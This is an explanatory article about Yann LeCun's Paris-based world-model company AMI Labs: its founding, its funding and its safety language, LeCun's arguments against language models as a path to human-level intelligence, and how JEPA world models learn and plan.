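# AMI Labs: Yann LeCun's world-model company and AI labs founded without an extinction-risk rationale

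## How AMI Labs was founded and what it says it is for

Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) is an AI company based in Paris. Its acronym sounds like the French word for "friend". Yann LeCun, one of the most prominent AI researchers, co-founded it in December 2025, at the end of twelve years at Meta. The company researches world models, which it hopes will succeed where large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, fall short. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, before it had a product to sell.

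ChatGPT and its rival Claude are built on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Developers train them on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting them until their predictions are good. Abilities such as translating, answering questions and writing code come from that training and some further tuning. LeCun thinks LLMs are useful but does not believe they can lead to human-level intelligence.

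A world model predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of an agent's own actions. For example, it should predict where a cup near the edge of a table will end up, given a camera image of the cup and a proposed movement of a robot's arm. A machine with a good world model can predict the outcomes of several movements and then carry out the one with the best outcome.

Much of the public argument about AI companies concerns existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs to machines. Researchers who fear such an outcome from AI mostly worry that developers will build systems more capable than people, fail to give them the intended goals, and then be unable to correct or stop them.

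A lab's founding rationale is the reasons its founders give publicly, at the start, for why the lab should exist. It is a safety rationale if it rests on the danger of advanced AI and the lab's own role in reducing that danger. Typically the founders argue that somebody will build the technology anyway, so careful people should be among the builders. Product safety, a more ordinary goal, means that the system works reliably and does not injure people in its intended use. A company can promise this, as elevator manufacturers do, without taking a position on risks to humanity.

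Several of the best-known labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, started from a safety rationale. When the leading companies all say they worry about extinction, an outsider can hardly tell how the worry affects what they do, or whether they would talk about safety without it. AMI is a useful case because it has similar ambitions and a great deal of money, but its most famous founder dismisses the worry. AMI still promises safe systems, which shows that a company can make that promise for reasons other than fear of extinction. AMI also matters for a practical reason, because if the people who fear advanced AI are right, a company that succeeds in building it creates the danger whatever its founders believe.

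### LeCun and his departure from Meta

LeCun studied in France and Canada and spent his early career at AT&T Bell Labs in New Jersey, where he worked on systems that could read text in digitized images. He has taught at New York University since 2003. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. He joined Facebook in 2013 and co-founded its research division, Facebook AI Research (FAIR). He directed FAIR for five years and was then Meta's chief AI scientist for seven. When he left, the Associated Press (2025) noted that FAIR had often worked on problems with no direct tie to commercial products.

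AMI began as a project of the same name inside FAIR. By LeCun's account, given in a talk at the Paris technology fair VivaTech and reported in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Joëlle Pineau led the work until she left Meta, and both Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, backed it. Then, in June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale and recruited its head, Alexandr Wang, to help lead a team working on "superintelligence". Zuckerberg also set up a unit called TBD Lab to connect FAIR with the group behind Llama, Meta's own LLM, which drew FAIR into short-term work. There was talk of restricting what researchers could publish. At another event, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, LeCun said the bigger reason for leaving Meta was commercial. He saw the uses of world models in industrial process control,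 power plants and drug manufacturing, and Meta does not sell to industry.

This is LeCun's own account of his departure, and he had reasons to make it sound like a choice. Events at Meta suggest that he was also losing influence there. He had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, but after the reorganization he reported to Wang. That fall, Meta began cutting about 600 AI jobs, disproportionately at FAIR. Storyboard18 reported that many observers saw these changes as a sign of a smaller role for the group LeCun had built. Both accounts could be true, and neither involves danger from AI. LeCun's complaint about publication even conflicts with the views of some safety advocates. He has long argued for making the key components of powerful models public, which they consider too risky.

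LeCun announced his departure from Meta in a social media post on November 19, 2025, and stayed until the end of the year. He wrote that he was creating a company to continue the research program he had pursued with colleagues at FAIR, at New York University and elsewhere. Its goal was "the next big revolution in AI", meaning machines that understand the physical world, have lasting memory, and can reason and plan complex sequences of actions. Capital Brief quotes him as writing that pursuing the goal "in an independent entity is a way to maximise its broad impact". Some of the applications would overlap with Meta's business, but many would not. Meta was to be a partner but not an investor, according to Smith (2025), in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*.

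### The first year

LeCun and his co-founders incorporated AMI in Paris in December 2025. At a conference that month, he said they chose Paris because Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by generative AI, so a different kind of research had to happen elsewhere. On December 18 he named as chief executive Alexandre LeBrun, a French entrepreneur who had founded Nabla, which makes AI software for doctors. LeCun is executive chairman. He is the company's public face and the source of its research program, but LeBrun runs the company day to day.

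The company launched publicly in January 2026 and announced its first funding on March 10. Investors put in $1.03 billion (about €890 million) at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, which made AMI worth about $4.5 billion once their cash was included. LeCun had originally sought around €500 million. A seed round is normally a startup's first and smallest, but this one was probably the largest any European startup had raised. According to Tech Europe's *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, those involved began calling it a "coconut" instead of a seed. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) noted that the company was not yet three months old.

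Five firms co-led the round: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, the personal investment firm of Amazon's founder. Other backers include Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures, Singapore's Temasek, the French public bank Bpifrance, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. Some backers could also become customers, since AMI lists wearables and industrial automation among its intended uses, and Samsung makes wearables and Toyota runs car factories.

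Most of AMI's leadership came from Meta, according to The Next Web's *Yann LeCun just raised $1bn to prove the AI industry has got it wrong* (2026). Michael Rabbat, a former director of research science at Meta, is vice president of world models. Pascale Fung, a former senior director of AI research there, is chief research and innovation officer, and Laurent Solly, Meta's former vice president for Europe, is chief operating officer. The chief science officer, Saining Xie, came from Google DeepMind. AMI has offices in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore, and LeCun presents it as one of the few frontier labs that are "neither Chinese nor American".

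Nabla is AMI's first partner. It gets first access to AMI's world models and hopes to use them in healthcare systems that American regulators could certify. LeBrun remains Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist while running AMI, so the partnership is weaker evidence of outside demand than a contract with an unconnected hospital or manufacturer would be.

At the time of the funding, LeCun told journalists that AMI would spend its first year entirely on research and development. It would begin talks with corporate partners within one to two years, and hoped to have what he called "fairly universal intelligent systems", fit for almost any field, within three to five. In a BBC News interview that appeared in early July 2026, he said AMI would spend the rest of the year refining its model and hoped to see it used in industry in 2027, as the Daily Observer's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026) reported.

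In July, a new venture capital firm, Extelligence Invest, named LeCun as a partner, but the plan collapsed within eight hours over undisclosed "exclusive relationships", according to *Yann LeCun's VC fund Extelligence collapses in hours* (Dina, 2026). On August 5 he joined another new firm, 224 Ventures, alongside Oriol Vinyals, who had been a technical lead of Google's Gemini models until that day. *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the firm manages more than $100 million and invests $1 million to $5 million each in young AI companies. LeCun kept his position at AMI. The forecasting company FutureSearch, in *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, considered the second job only a mild risk to AMI's progress because LeBrun was already running the company.

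FutureSearch also observed that AMI had so far produced theoretical papers but no trained models that others could download. It put the median date for a first public product, model or programming interface at May 2028, with a range from March 2027 to January 2031. The forecaster admits to believing in LLMs. On October 29, LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a paper arguing that a small model well supplied with data can represent the world better than an LLM 660 times its size. Cadot (2026) covered the paper for French readers in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...*.

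### Safety in the company's own words

AMI Labs says at the start of its website that its systems should understand the real world, have persistent memory, be able to reason and plan, and be "controllable and safe". It mentions safety twice more in the same short text. It says its systems will plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails", meaning limits they must respect while pursuing a task. It also lists industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare as fields where "reliability, controllability, and safety really matter".

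The website does not mention extinction, catastrophe, the misuse of AI, or any danger from the systems other companies are building. Neither does the press release of March 10, which is carried by Cathay Capital, one of the lead investors, as *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026). In it, the company repeats the four aims almost word for word and adds that its systems will plan "with an emphasis on safety and reliability". A safety rationale needs a danger from advanced AI and a role for the lab in reducing it, and AMI's founding texts contain neither. They do include a safety claim about AMI's own products as one of the company's four goals.

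It is less clear how much that claim covers. The list of industries suggests product safety, since a controller in a chemical plant or a device on a patient's wrist has to work and must not hurt anyone. But people worried about existential risk would also use "controllable" for what they fear advanced AI will not be, and AMI does not define the word. LeCun's departure post listed four aims, understanding, memory, reasoning and planning, none of which was safety. The company later merged reasoning and planning and made "controllable and safe" the fourth aim. This was probably not done for the benefit of investors and customers, because LeCun had used nearly the same list in an earlier talk in Paris. In the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the last item is systems that are controllable and safe "by design", and "not by fine-tuning", which he described as the method for LLMs. The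 fourth aim therefore began as a technical comparison with LLMs, and a listener can accept it as a reason to prefer AMI's approach without thinking that either technology threatens humanity.

LeCun, AMI's chairman, has openly rejected extinction risk in interviews. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity. He is the only one of the three 2018 Turing laureates without deep concern about the technology's risks. AMI has not put that view into its mission text or its funding announcement, and not everything LeCun tells reporters is the company's position. For example, the company's two leaders describe LLMs differently. LeCun calls them a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, while LeBrun told the news site TechCrunch in July that world models complement LLMs and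 do not replace them. Still, LeCun's views are good evidence of why the company exists, since the research program was his before the company existed.

Around the time of the launch, in the spring of 2026, LeCun had similarly told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that scenarios of AI threatening humanity were exaggerated, and that he saw no danger in today's systems because he did not consider them intelligent. That reason applies only to language models. AMI's launch note, reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *AMI Labs Raised $1.03B*, promises "universally intelligent systems", so LeCun needs a different reason for seeing no danger in those.

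## The claim that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence

LeCun started AMI because he thinks most of the industry is pursuing the wrong approach. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that investors had spent hundreds of billions of dollars expecting LLMs to reach human-level intelligence. "It's complete BS," he added. According to French Tech Journal's report from VivaTech, he does grant that LLMs are superhuman at translation and some coding.

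LeCun claims that no amount of further work on LLMs will produce human-level intelligence. A company could justify itself with a much weaker claim that is easier to establish, for example that LLMs are bad at running chemical plants. LeCun has several arguments for his stronger claim, and some are better than others.

### The four-year-old's data

LeCun's best-known argument compares how much data a child sees with how much an LLM reads. Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor whose fund backs AMI, gives LeCun's current figures. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Each optic nerve has roughly a million fibers, each carrying about one byte a second, so the two eyes together deliver about 2 megabytes a second. Over the child's waking hours, that comes to about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes. The text used to train a large LLM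 also comes to about 10^14 bytes, which LeCun says would take a person some 400,000 years to read. Because a small child takes in as much raw data through vision alone as the largest LLMs get from text, LeCun concludes that training on text will never be enough to reach human-level intelligence.

LeCun's earlier figures favored the child more. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records a version in which each nerve fiber carried ten bytes a second, giving the child 10^15 bytes, compared with about 10^13 for the LLM's text. LeCun said at the time that the child had seen 50 times more data than the biggest LLMs. The newer figures eliminate that lead, so the argument now has to rest on the kind of data rather than the amount.

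A more basic problem is that raw byte counts do not measure information. By LeCun's method, a child who stares at a white wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes and learns almost nothing. A page of a physics textbook takes up a few kilobytes and may hold the result of a century's work. Most of what the eye receives repeats what it received a moment earlier, whereas text summarizes what people have already understood.

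In the version Le recorded, LeCun answers that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. A network trained this way learns by predicting hidden parts of its data from the visible parts, without human labels. If nothing in a scene could be inferred from the rest of it, there would be nothing to learn. This is a good reason to think that machines can learn from video, but not a reason to think that they can't learn enough from text.

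People who are blind from birth receive none of the bytes in LeCun's calculation, yet they grow up with ordinary human intelligence. This suggests that the amount of visual data matters much less than his comparison implies, though it doesn't show that text alone is sufficient, since blind people still have touch, hearing and a body to act with. The record of world models also suggests that more video alone is not enough to match a child's understanding. *Data-hungry World Models* (Chatellier, 2026) reports that V-JEPA 2, a world model that LeCun's colleagues built at Meta, needed more than a million hours of training video. That is over 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, and no machine yet has a four-year-old's grasp of the world.

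### Errors that pile up

An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun argues that mistakes must therefore accumulate. If each token has an independent probability e of being wrong, and one wrong token ruins the answer, then an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1−e)^n. LeCun put this formula on a slide at Harvard in 2024. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, repeats the conclusion that LLMs' errors "diverge exponentially with prediction length".

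If each step has a 1 percent chance of error, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37 percent of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. If LLMs worked this way, they would almost never complete long pieces of work.

The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on wrong assumptions. Many errors are harmless, since an awkward word rarely spoils an essay. More importantly, the steps are not independent if a model can notice and repair its earlier mistakes. If it repairs 99 of every 100, the effective error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, and the chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

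Testing the work in stages helps even when the model still makes errors at the same rate. If it splits the 1,000 steps into ten stretches of 100, with a reliable test at the end of each, and redoes any stretch that fails, each stretch takes 2.7 tries on average and the whole job takes about 2,700 steps. With a single test at the end and a fresh start after every failure, the job would take about 23 million steps.

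On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17.4 million lines long, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). It is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

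If each of those lines were an independent step, even a 50 percent chance of a correct proof would require an error rate below one in 25 million lines. The proof does not require Claude to be that accurate, because Lean rejects an invalid step and the author can then replace it. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run several Lean proof-checkers over the result, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the organization behind Lean and a partner group as having "full confidence" in the result.

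Few tasks have a checker as strict as Lean, and LeCun's argument still has some force where no good test exists or where a mistake can't be undone, such as when a robot drops a glass. Such mistakes are part of why he wants machines to predict the results of an action before they take it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI threatens human extinction, as saying that the methods behind the proof should extend to "anything you can definitely test". This boundary differs from LeCun's because many physical tasks can be definitely tested. For example, a simulation can check whether a robot has stacked boxes.

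### Why video resists the LLM recipe

LeCun's argument about continuous data is more solid. At each step, an LLM scores every token in its vocabulary, which is possible because the vocabulary is a finite list of perhaps 100,000 tokens. No system can score every possible next frame of a video, because there are too many. Even a grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take 256^10,000 different forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

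One alternative is to have the network output a single picture and penalize it by the squared difference from what really happened. LeCun's example is a pen balanced on the palm of a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall when released, but not in which direction. If a pixel is equally likely to turn out black (0) or white (1) and the network outputs g, the expected penalty is ½g² + ½(1−g)², which is smallest when g is one half, or gray. The network learns to average the possible values of every uncertain pixel in this way, so the predicted picture is a smear of all the ways the pen could fall. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives his other example, a camera panning across a room the model has never seen, which also produces a blurry average.

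LeCun told Gamble that he had worked on the problem for more than 15 years and had essentially failed for the first ten, because he was trying to predict video at the pixel level. JEPA, his alternative, predicts an abstract representation that leaves out the unpredictable details.

Today's video generators pick one plausible outcome and draw it in full instead of producing a smear. LeCun objected at the RAISE Summit in July 2026 that they are inventing the details, French Tech Journal reported. This is no problem for a film, but a robot deciding where to put its hand would waste effort working out the position of every droplet in a splash, and the invented details may mislead it.

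This is a good case for world models that predict in an abstract space. It shows that the LLM recipe doesn't carry over unchanged to video, but not that a model trained mostly on text, perhaps with a separate world model to consult, cannot reach human-level intelligence. The approach is also not unique to AMI. Goldfeder and colleagues name Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 and Genie 2 alongside JEPA as examples.

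### The record of late 2026

LeCun makes an exception for coding and math. He told Gamble that LLMs work well in those fields because reasoning there is more or less "the mere manipulation of symbols." So the Riemann proof doesn't contradict what he was saying by the summer of 2026, but it does make the exception hard to reconcile with the argument from compounding errors. Proofs and programs are long chains of steps in which a single mistake can ruin the whole result. If LLMs do best there, compounding errors can't be their main limitation.

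In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of LLMs, calls the result amazing but points out that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months. That is a fair description of this proof, but it is a much more modest objection than LeCun's, since a machine that needs an expert's guidance today might need less of it next year.

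LLMs have also advanced outside mathematics, and by late 2026 they could do research calculations in physics and software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI reported in its September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that its new model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems. Astra scored lower on some other tests. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, another of the tests OpenAI reported.

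LeCun told Gamble that an intelligent system must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and that LLMs "are completely incapable of doing this". He also said that they cannot search for an answer and can only produce one. The most direct test of his position is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize that puts a model in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The model has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, predict what its moves will do and plan accordingly. In the spring of 2026, the best LLMs made almost no progress. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

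A few months later Astra scored 62.7 percent with a minimal setup that let it carry forward only its written notes, and 99.9 percent with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves had to come next. In the 99.9 percent setup, at its maximum reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. When ARC Prize separately allowed it to run code, it wrote search algorithms and planners. For one maze game with moving guards, it wrote a program that compared its predictions with what it then observed.

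By LeCun's definition, this is a world model. Astra built it out of symbols, during the game, with no training on video. ARC Prize says that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. If LeCun replied that a game with fixed rules is one more case of symbol manipulation, he would be extending his exception from coding and math to any situation that a model can write down in symbols, which covers a lot of what people do at work.

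LeCun could also say that Astra is no longer the kind of system he was criticizing, because OpenAI added extensive reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to the text prediction. In July 2025 he objected that LLMs use a fixed amount of computation on every response, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). Newer models write out long chains of reasoning first, so they can use more computation on hard problems. In the minimal setup, Astra's score rose from 17.5 percent on its low reasoning setting to 62.7 percent on the maximum, although it scored 35.2 percent with reasoning switched off. LeCun calls such chains a very inefficient workaround, and his criticism is fair on cost. The 62.7 percent run cost about $26,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Still, he claimed that the industry had entered a dead end,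 and it reached these results by extending LLMs.

LeCun himself replies by pointing to what machines still can't do in the physical world. At the RAISE Summit he said that there were still no domestic robots and no Level 5 cars, meaning cars that can drive themselves anywhere a person could, and that no machine can do what a 10-year-old or even a house cat can do. He called LLMs "completely useless, essentially" for real signals, such as video or industrial sensor data. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, reports that Alexandr Wang, LeCun's former boss at Meta, took the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun answered that an AI that still can't drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence.

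Taken literally, the remark about driving is too strong, since Waymo runs driverless taxis in several cities and publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers. But those cars work only in areas the company has prepared for, and their ability to drive doesn't come from a chatbot. Machines do lag behind animals in ordinary physical skill, though the cause is unsettled. LeCun blames the architecture, while Gamble points to a shortage of data. The best training data for robots comes from skilled operators steering them by hand, so its supply depends on how many robots a company owns and how many hours the operators can work. If this shortage is the main problem, more data could close much of the gap without a new architecture.

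The record of 2026 therefore contradicts much of what LeCun has said about LLMs. They can sustain very long chains of work when they can test that work, and they can model an unfamiliar environment and plan in it. The record does not contradict his claim that they handle noisy physical signals badly, and it offers no evidence that an LLM could run a power plant or clean a kitchen. AMI's business depends only on this part of his argument. Whether LLMs can reach "human-level intelligence" depends on whether the term includes physical tasks such as cleaning a kitchen.

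### Why AMI avoids the words AGI and superintelligence

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but both of AMI's leaders avoid the term. LeCun gave his reason before the company was founded, in the Paris talk that Language Log transcribed. He said that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized", which makes "general" the wrong word for a machine that matches it.

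Goldfeder and colleagues expand this remark into an argument that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that people think their intelligence is general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Because programs that play far better than Carlsen are not especially hard to write, they conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is less bad than the rest.

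They then reject the common definitions of AGI. A machine that could do anything computable is not feasible, because with finite resources no single method works best on every problem. A machine that matches human abilities is feasible but not general. If the definition is a list of tasks, no one can ever check whether a machine meets it, because the list keeps growing.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argues that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that this is general enough. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but most possible problems have no pattern and nobody will ever want them solved. People who use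 the term AGI mean the ability to solve problems that someone does want solved, and human abilities are unusually broad across those problems.

The paper proposes replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks they can't. The measure of progress is how fast the system learns new skills. The paper leaves open what counts as useful, so the measure is not yet complete. LeCun's definition is more ambitious than many it replaces, including OpenAI's, which requires AGI to outperform people only at "most economically valuable work".

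The emphasis on specialists also fits awkwardly with AMI's plans. The paper says the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry, and it calls universal generality a myth in practice. Yet LeCun told Gamble that the company is building "generic foundation models" for anything physical that needs an intelligent controller. A generic model could serve as the base for many specialists, which is probably what LeCun has in mind. But the paper concedes that a single large model can also specialize by routing different queries to different parts of the model. LLM developers already do this, so the case for specialization doesn't count against LLMs in particular.

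LeBrun has a simpler reason for avoiding terms like "AGI" and "superintelligence". He says they have no useful definitions, according to Performance Golf's *AMI Labs CEO Alexandre LeBrun avoids terms like AGI and superintelligence* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Two statements that September supported his point. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there". As AGI Society pointed out, neither of them gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Avoiding the terms may also spare AMI some questions about how it would control a superintelligence, though neither LeCun nor LeBrun gives that as a reason.

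LeBrun is also milder about the competition. He says world models complement LLMs, while LeCun calls LLMs a "dead end". Their positions differ mostly in emphasis, since LeCun also sees a role for LLMs and expects language to survive as "an interface to a system that thinks". As a chief executive looking for partners, LeBrun has little reason to tell companies that already use LLMs that they chose the wrong technology.

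### One forecaster's odds

In August 2026 FutureSearch estimated a 15 percent chance that an AMI world model would beat the leading LLMs on a recognized benchmark before 2028. For that to happen, AMI must release a system and compare it with LLMs, not just with other world models, on a widely recognized or independently verified test. FutureSearch thought a win was most likely in physical reasoning, planning from video and predicting the results of movement, where LLMs are weak. It considered a win less likely because LeBrun had talked of complementing LLMs, which suggested that AMI was not trying to compete with them publicly.

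In the same forecast, AMI's valuation at the end of 2027 is most likely still $4.5 billion, with an 80 percent range of $4.4 billion to $18.5 billion. The median is unchanged because AMI has about an even chance of not raising money again by then. Its first round could pay a team of 30 to 50 people for years. AMI came last on every measure among the new labs that FutureSearch compared, though the forecaster thought a personal bias toward LLMs might explain that.

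These are one person's estimates, but LeCun's timetable is hardly more ambitious. Three weeks after giving AMI three to five years to reach its goal, he said at Brown University that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. LLM developers will keep improving their models in the meantime. FutureSearch made its forecast a month before Astra's release, and LLMs now leave a world model almost no room to do better on ARC-AGI-3.

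## How AMI's world models learn and plan

AMI's world models are based on the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022 to avoid predicting pixels. In Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), he calls it "a system that learns to represent videos really well". AMI has not released a trained model, so the evidence about JEPA comes mostly from Meta and from LeCun's university collaborations.

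### Predicting a representation

Training starts with two related inputs, x and y. In a video model, y might be a complete clip and x the same clip with patches missing. A network called an encoder turns x into a representation, a list of numbers that keeps some details of the input and drops others. A second encoder does the same for y. Another network, the predictor, takes the representation of x and guesses the representation of y. Training then adjusts the networks to bring the guess closer to the target, which means reducing this loss:

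loss = ‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖

E and E′ are the two encoders, and P is the predictor. The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers, for example the sum of the absolute differences between matching entries.

The loss does not measure pixel error, so the encoder can drop unpredictable details. But a planner can only use what the representation keeps. If the encoder drops a thin cable on the floor because the cable rarely helps with prediction, the planner can't steer the robot around it.

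### Collapse

This loss has a serious flaw. Suppose both encoders output the same list of numbers, c, for every input, and the predictor outputs c as well:

E(x) = E′(y) = c for every x and y, and P(c) = c,
so loss = ‖c − c‖ = 0.

A JEPA can get a perfect prediction score with a representation that can't distinguish a cup from a car, a failure researchers call collapse. This can happen because the network that produces its targets is also learning. LLMs avoid collapse because their target is the next word of an existing text, which training can't change to make the prediction easier.

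The older remedy is to make the second encoder a slow copy of the first. After each training step, the second encoder's internal settings move slightly toward those of the first, but training never adjusts them directly to reduce the loss. The targets therefore change slowly and can't simply shift to match the predictions. This usually works, but the constant solution still has a loss of zero, so the formula doesn't rule it out.

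In November 2025 LeCun and Randall Balestriero, a researcher at Brown University, proposed a more principled remedy in *LeJEPA* (2025). They dropped the slow copy and added a second term to the loss:

loss = (1 − λ) × (distance between the representations of two related inputs) + λ × (distance from a Gaussian)

The number λ sets the weight of the second term, called SIGReg. This term measures how far a batch of representations is from an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points centered on zero and spread equally in all directions. A collapsed network puts every point in the same place, so the penalty is large. The basic version of the method compares the two representations directly, without a predictor. Balestriero and LeCun tested the method on more than 60 network designs with up to 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Its core takes fewer than 50 lines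 of code.

*LeJEPA* concludes that this eliminates collapse "by design", but training still collapsed in some later experiments. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), Balestriero and LeCun report that 3 of the 36 training runs with the default λ collapsed, as did training with every other value of λ they tried. Limiting the size of each training update prevented most of these failures but not all.

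Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, criticize the Gaussian target. They found that LeJEPA's representations do not reach it, partly because the two terms of the loss conflict. One term pulls the representations of related inputs together, which ties each representation's length to its direction, but in an isotropic Gaussian the two are independent. With a looser target, they matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of labeled photographs, in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. Their result is more an improvement to the recipe than a refutation of it, but it weakens any guarantee that assumes training has reached the Gaussian.

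### Choosing actions

For a network that fills in missing video to choose what to do, its predictor must also take an action as input. It then predicts the next representation from the current one and a proposed movement. Feeding each prediction back in with another action gives a forecast several steps ahead.

To plan, the system encodes a camera image of the present, x, and a picture of the goal, g. It then looks for the sequence of T actions whose predicted end state is closest to the goal:

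best actions = the a₁, …, a_T that minimize ‖P(E(x), a₁, …, a_T) − E(g)‖

There are too many possible sequences to try them all. A common method is to draw several hundred at random, score each one with the formula, keep the best few, draw new sequences similar to those, and repeat. The robot carries out only the first action of the best-scoring sequence. Then it takes a new picture and plans again, so a wrong prediction usually causes one bad movement instead of a whole bad plan.

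Engineers call this model predictive control. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues point out in *stable-worldmodel* (2026) that predictive models have been used to guide decisions since the control theory of the 1960s and 1970s. Engineers mostly wrote those early models by hand, while a JEPA learns its model from data.

The formula scores a plan only by how far from the goal it ends. A plan that knocks over a glass on the way scores as well as one that doesn't if both end in the same place. The guardrails AMI promises would be additional penalties or constraints in this search.

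### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

The best-known test of this method is V-JEPA 2, which Meta's FAIR released in June 2025. LeCun and Michael Rabbat, now AMI's vice president of world models, were among its authors. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. First, an encoder with about a billion parameters learned to fill in missing patches in more than a million hours of internet video. The team then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and a record of the arm's movements. People had operated the arm by remote control, and the clips included failures as well as successes.

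The team then ran the system, without further training, on arms of the same type in two labs that did not appear in the training data. They set each task's goal with a photograph of the desired result. For comparison, they tested Octo, a model that imitates recorded movements instead of planning. Octo had learned from more than a million robot recordings before the team trained it further on the same collection of arm videos. The table gives success rates averaged over the two labs, with ten attempts at each task in each lab.

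| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for 62 hours of robot video, though there were few attempts. Oddly, the arm succeeded more often at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, so details of the set-up may matter as much as the model.

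In one of the labs, the team also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator that they had adapted to predict the results of the arm's actions. With Cosmos, the arm reached the right position in 80 percent of attempts but never picked up and placed an object. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. The comparison is the best evidence for LeCun's claim that drawing every detail of the future wastes effort. It was not entirely even, however, because the team knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so nobody had had time to refine the method. V-JEPA 2 was also slow. At 16 seconds an action, the 18 steps allowed for moving a cup take almost five minutes.

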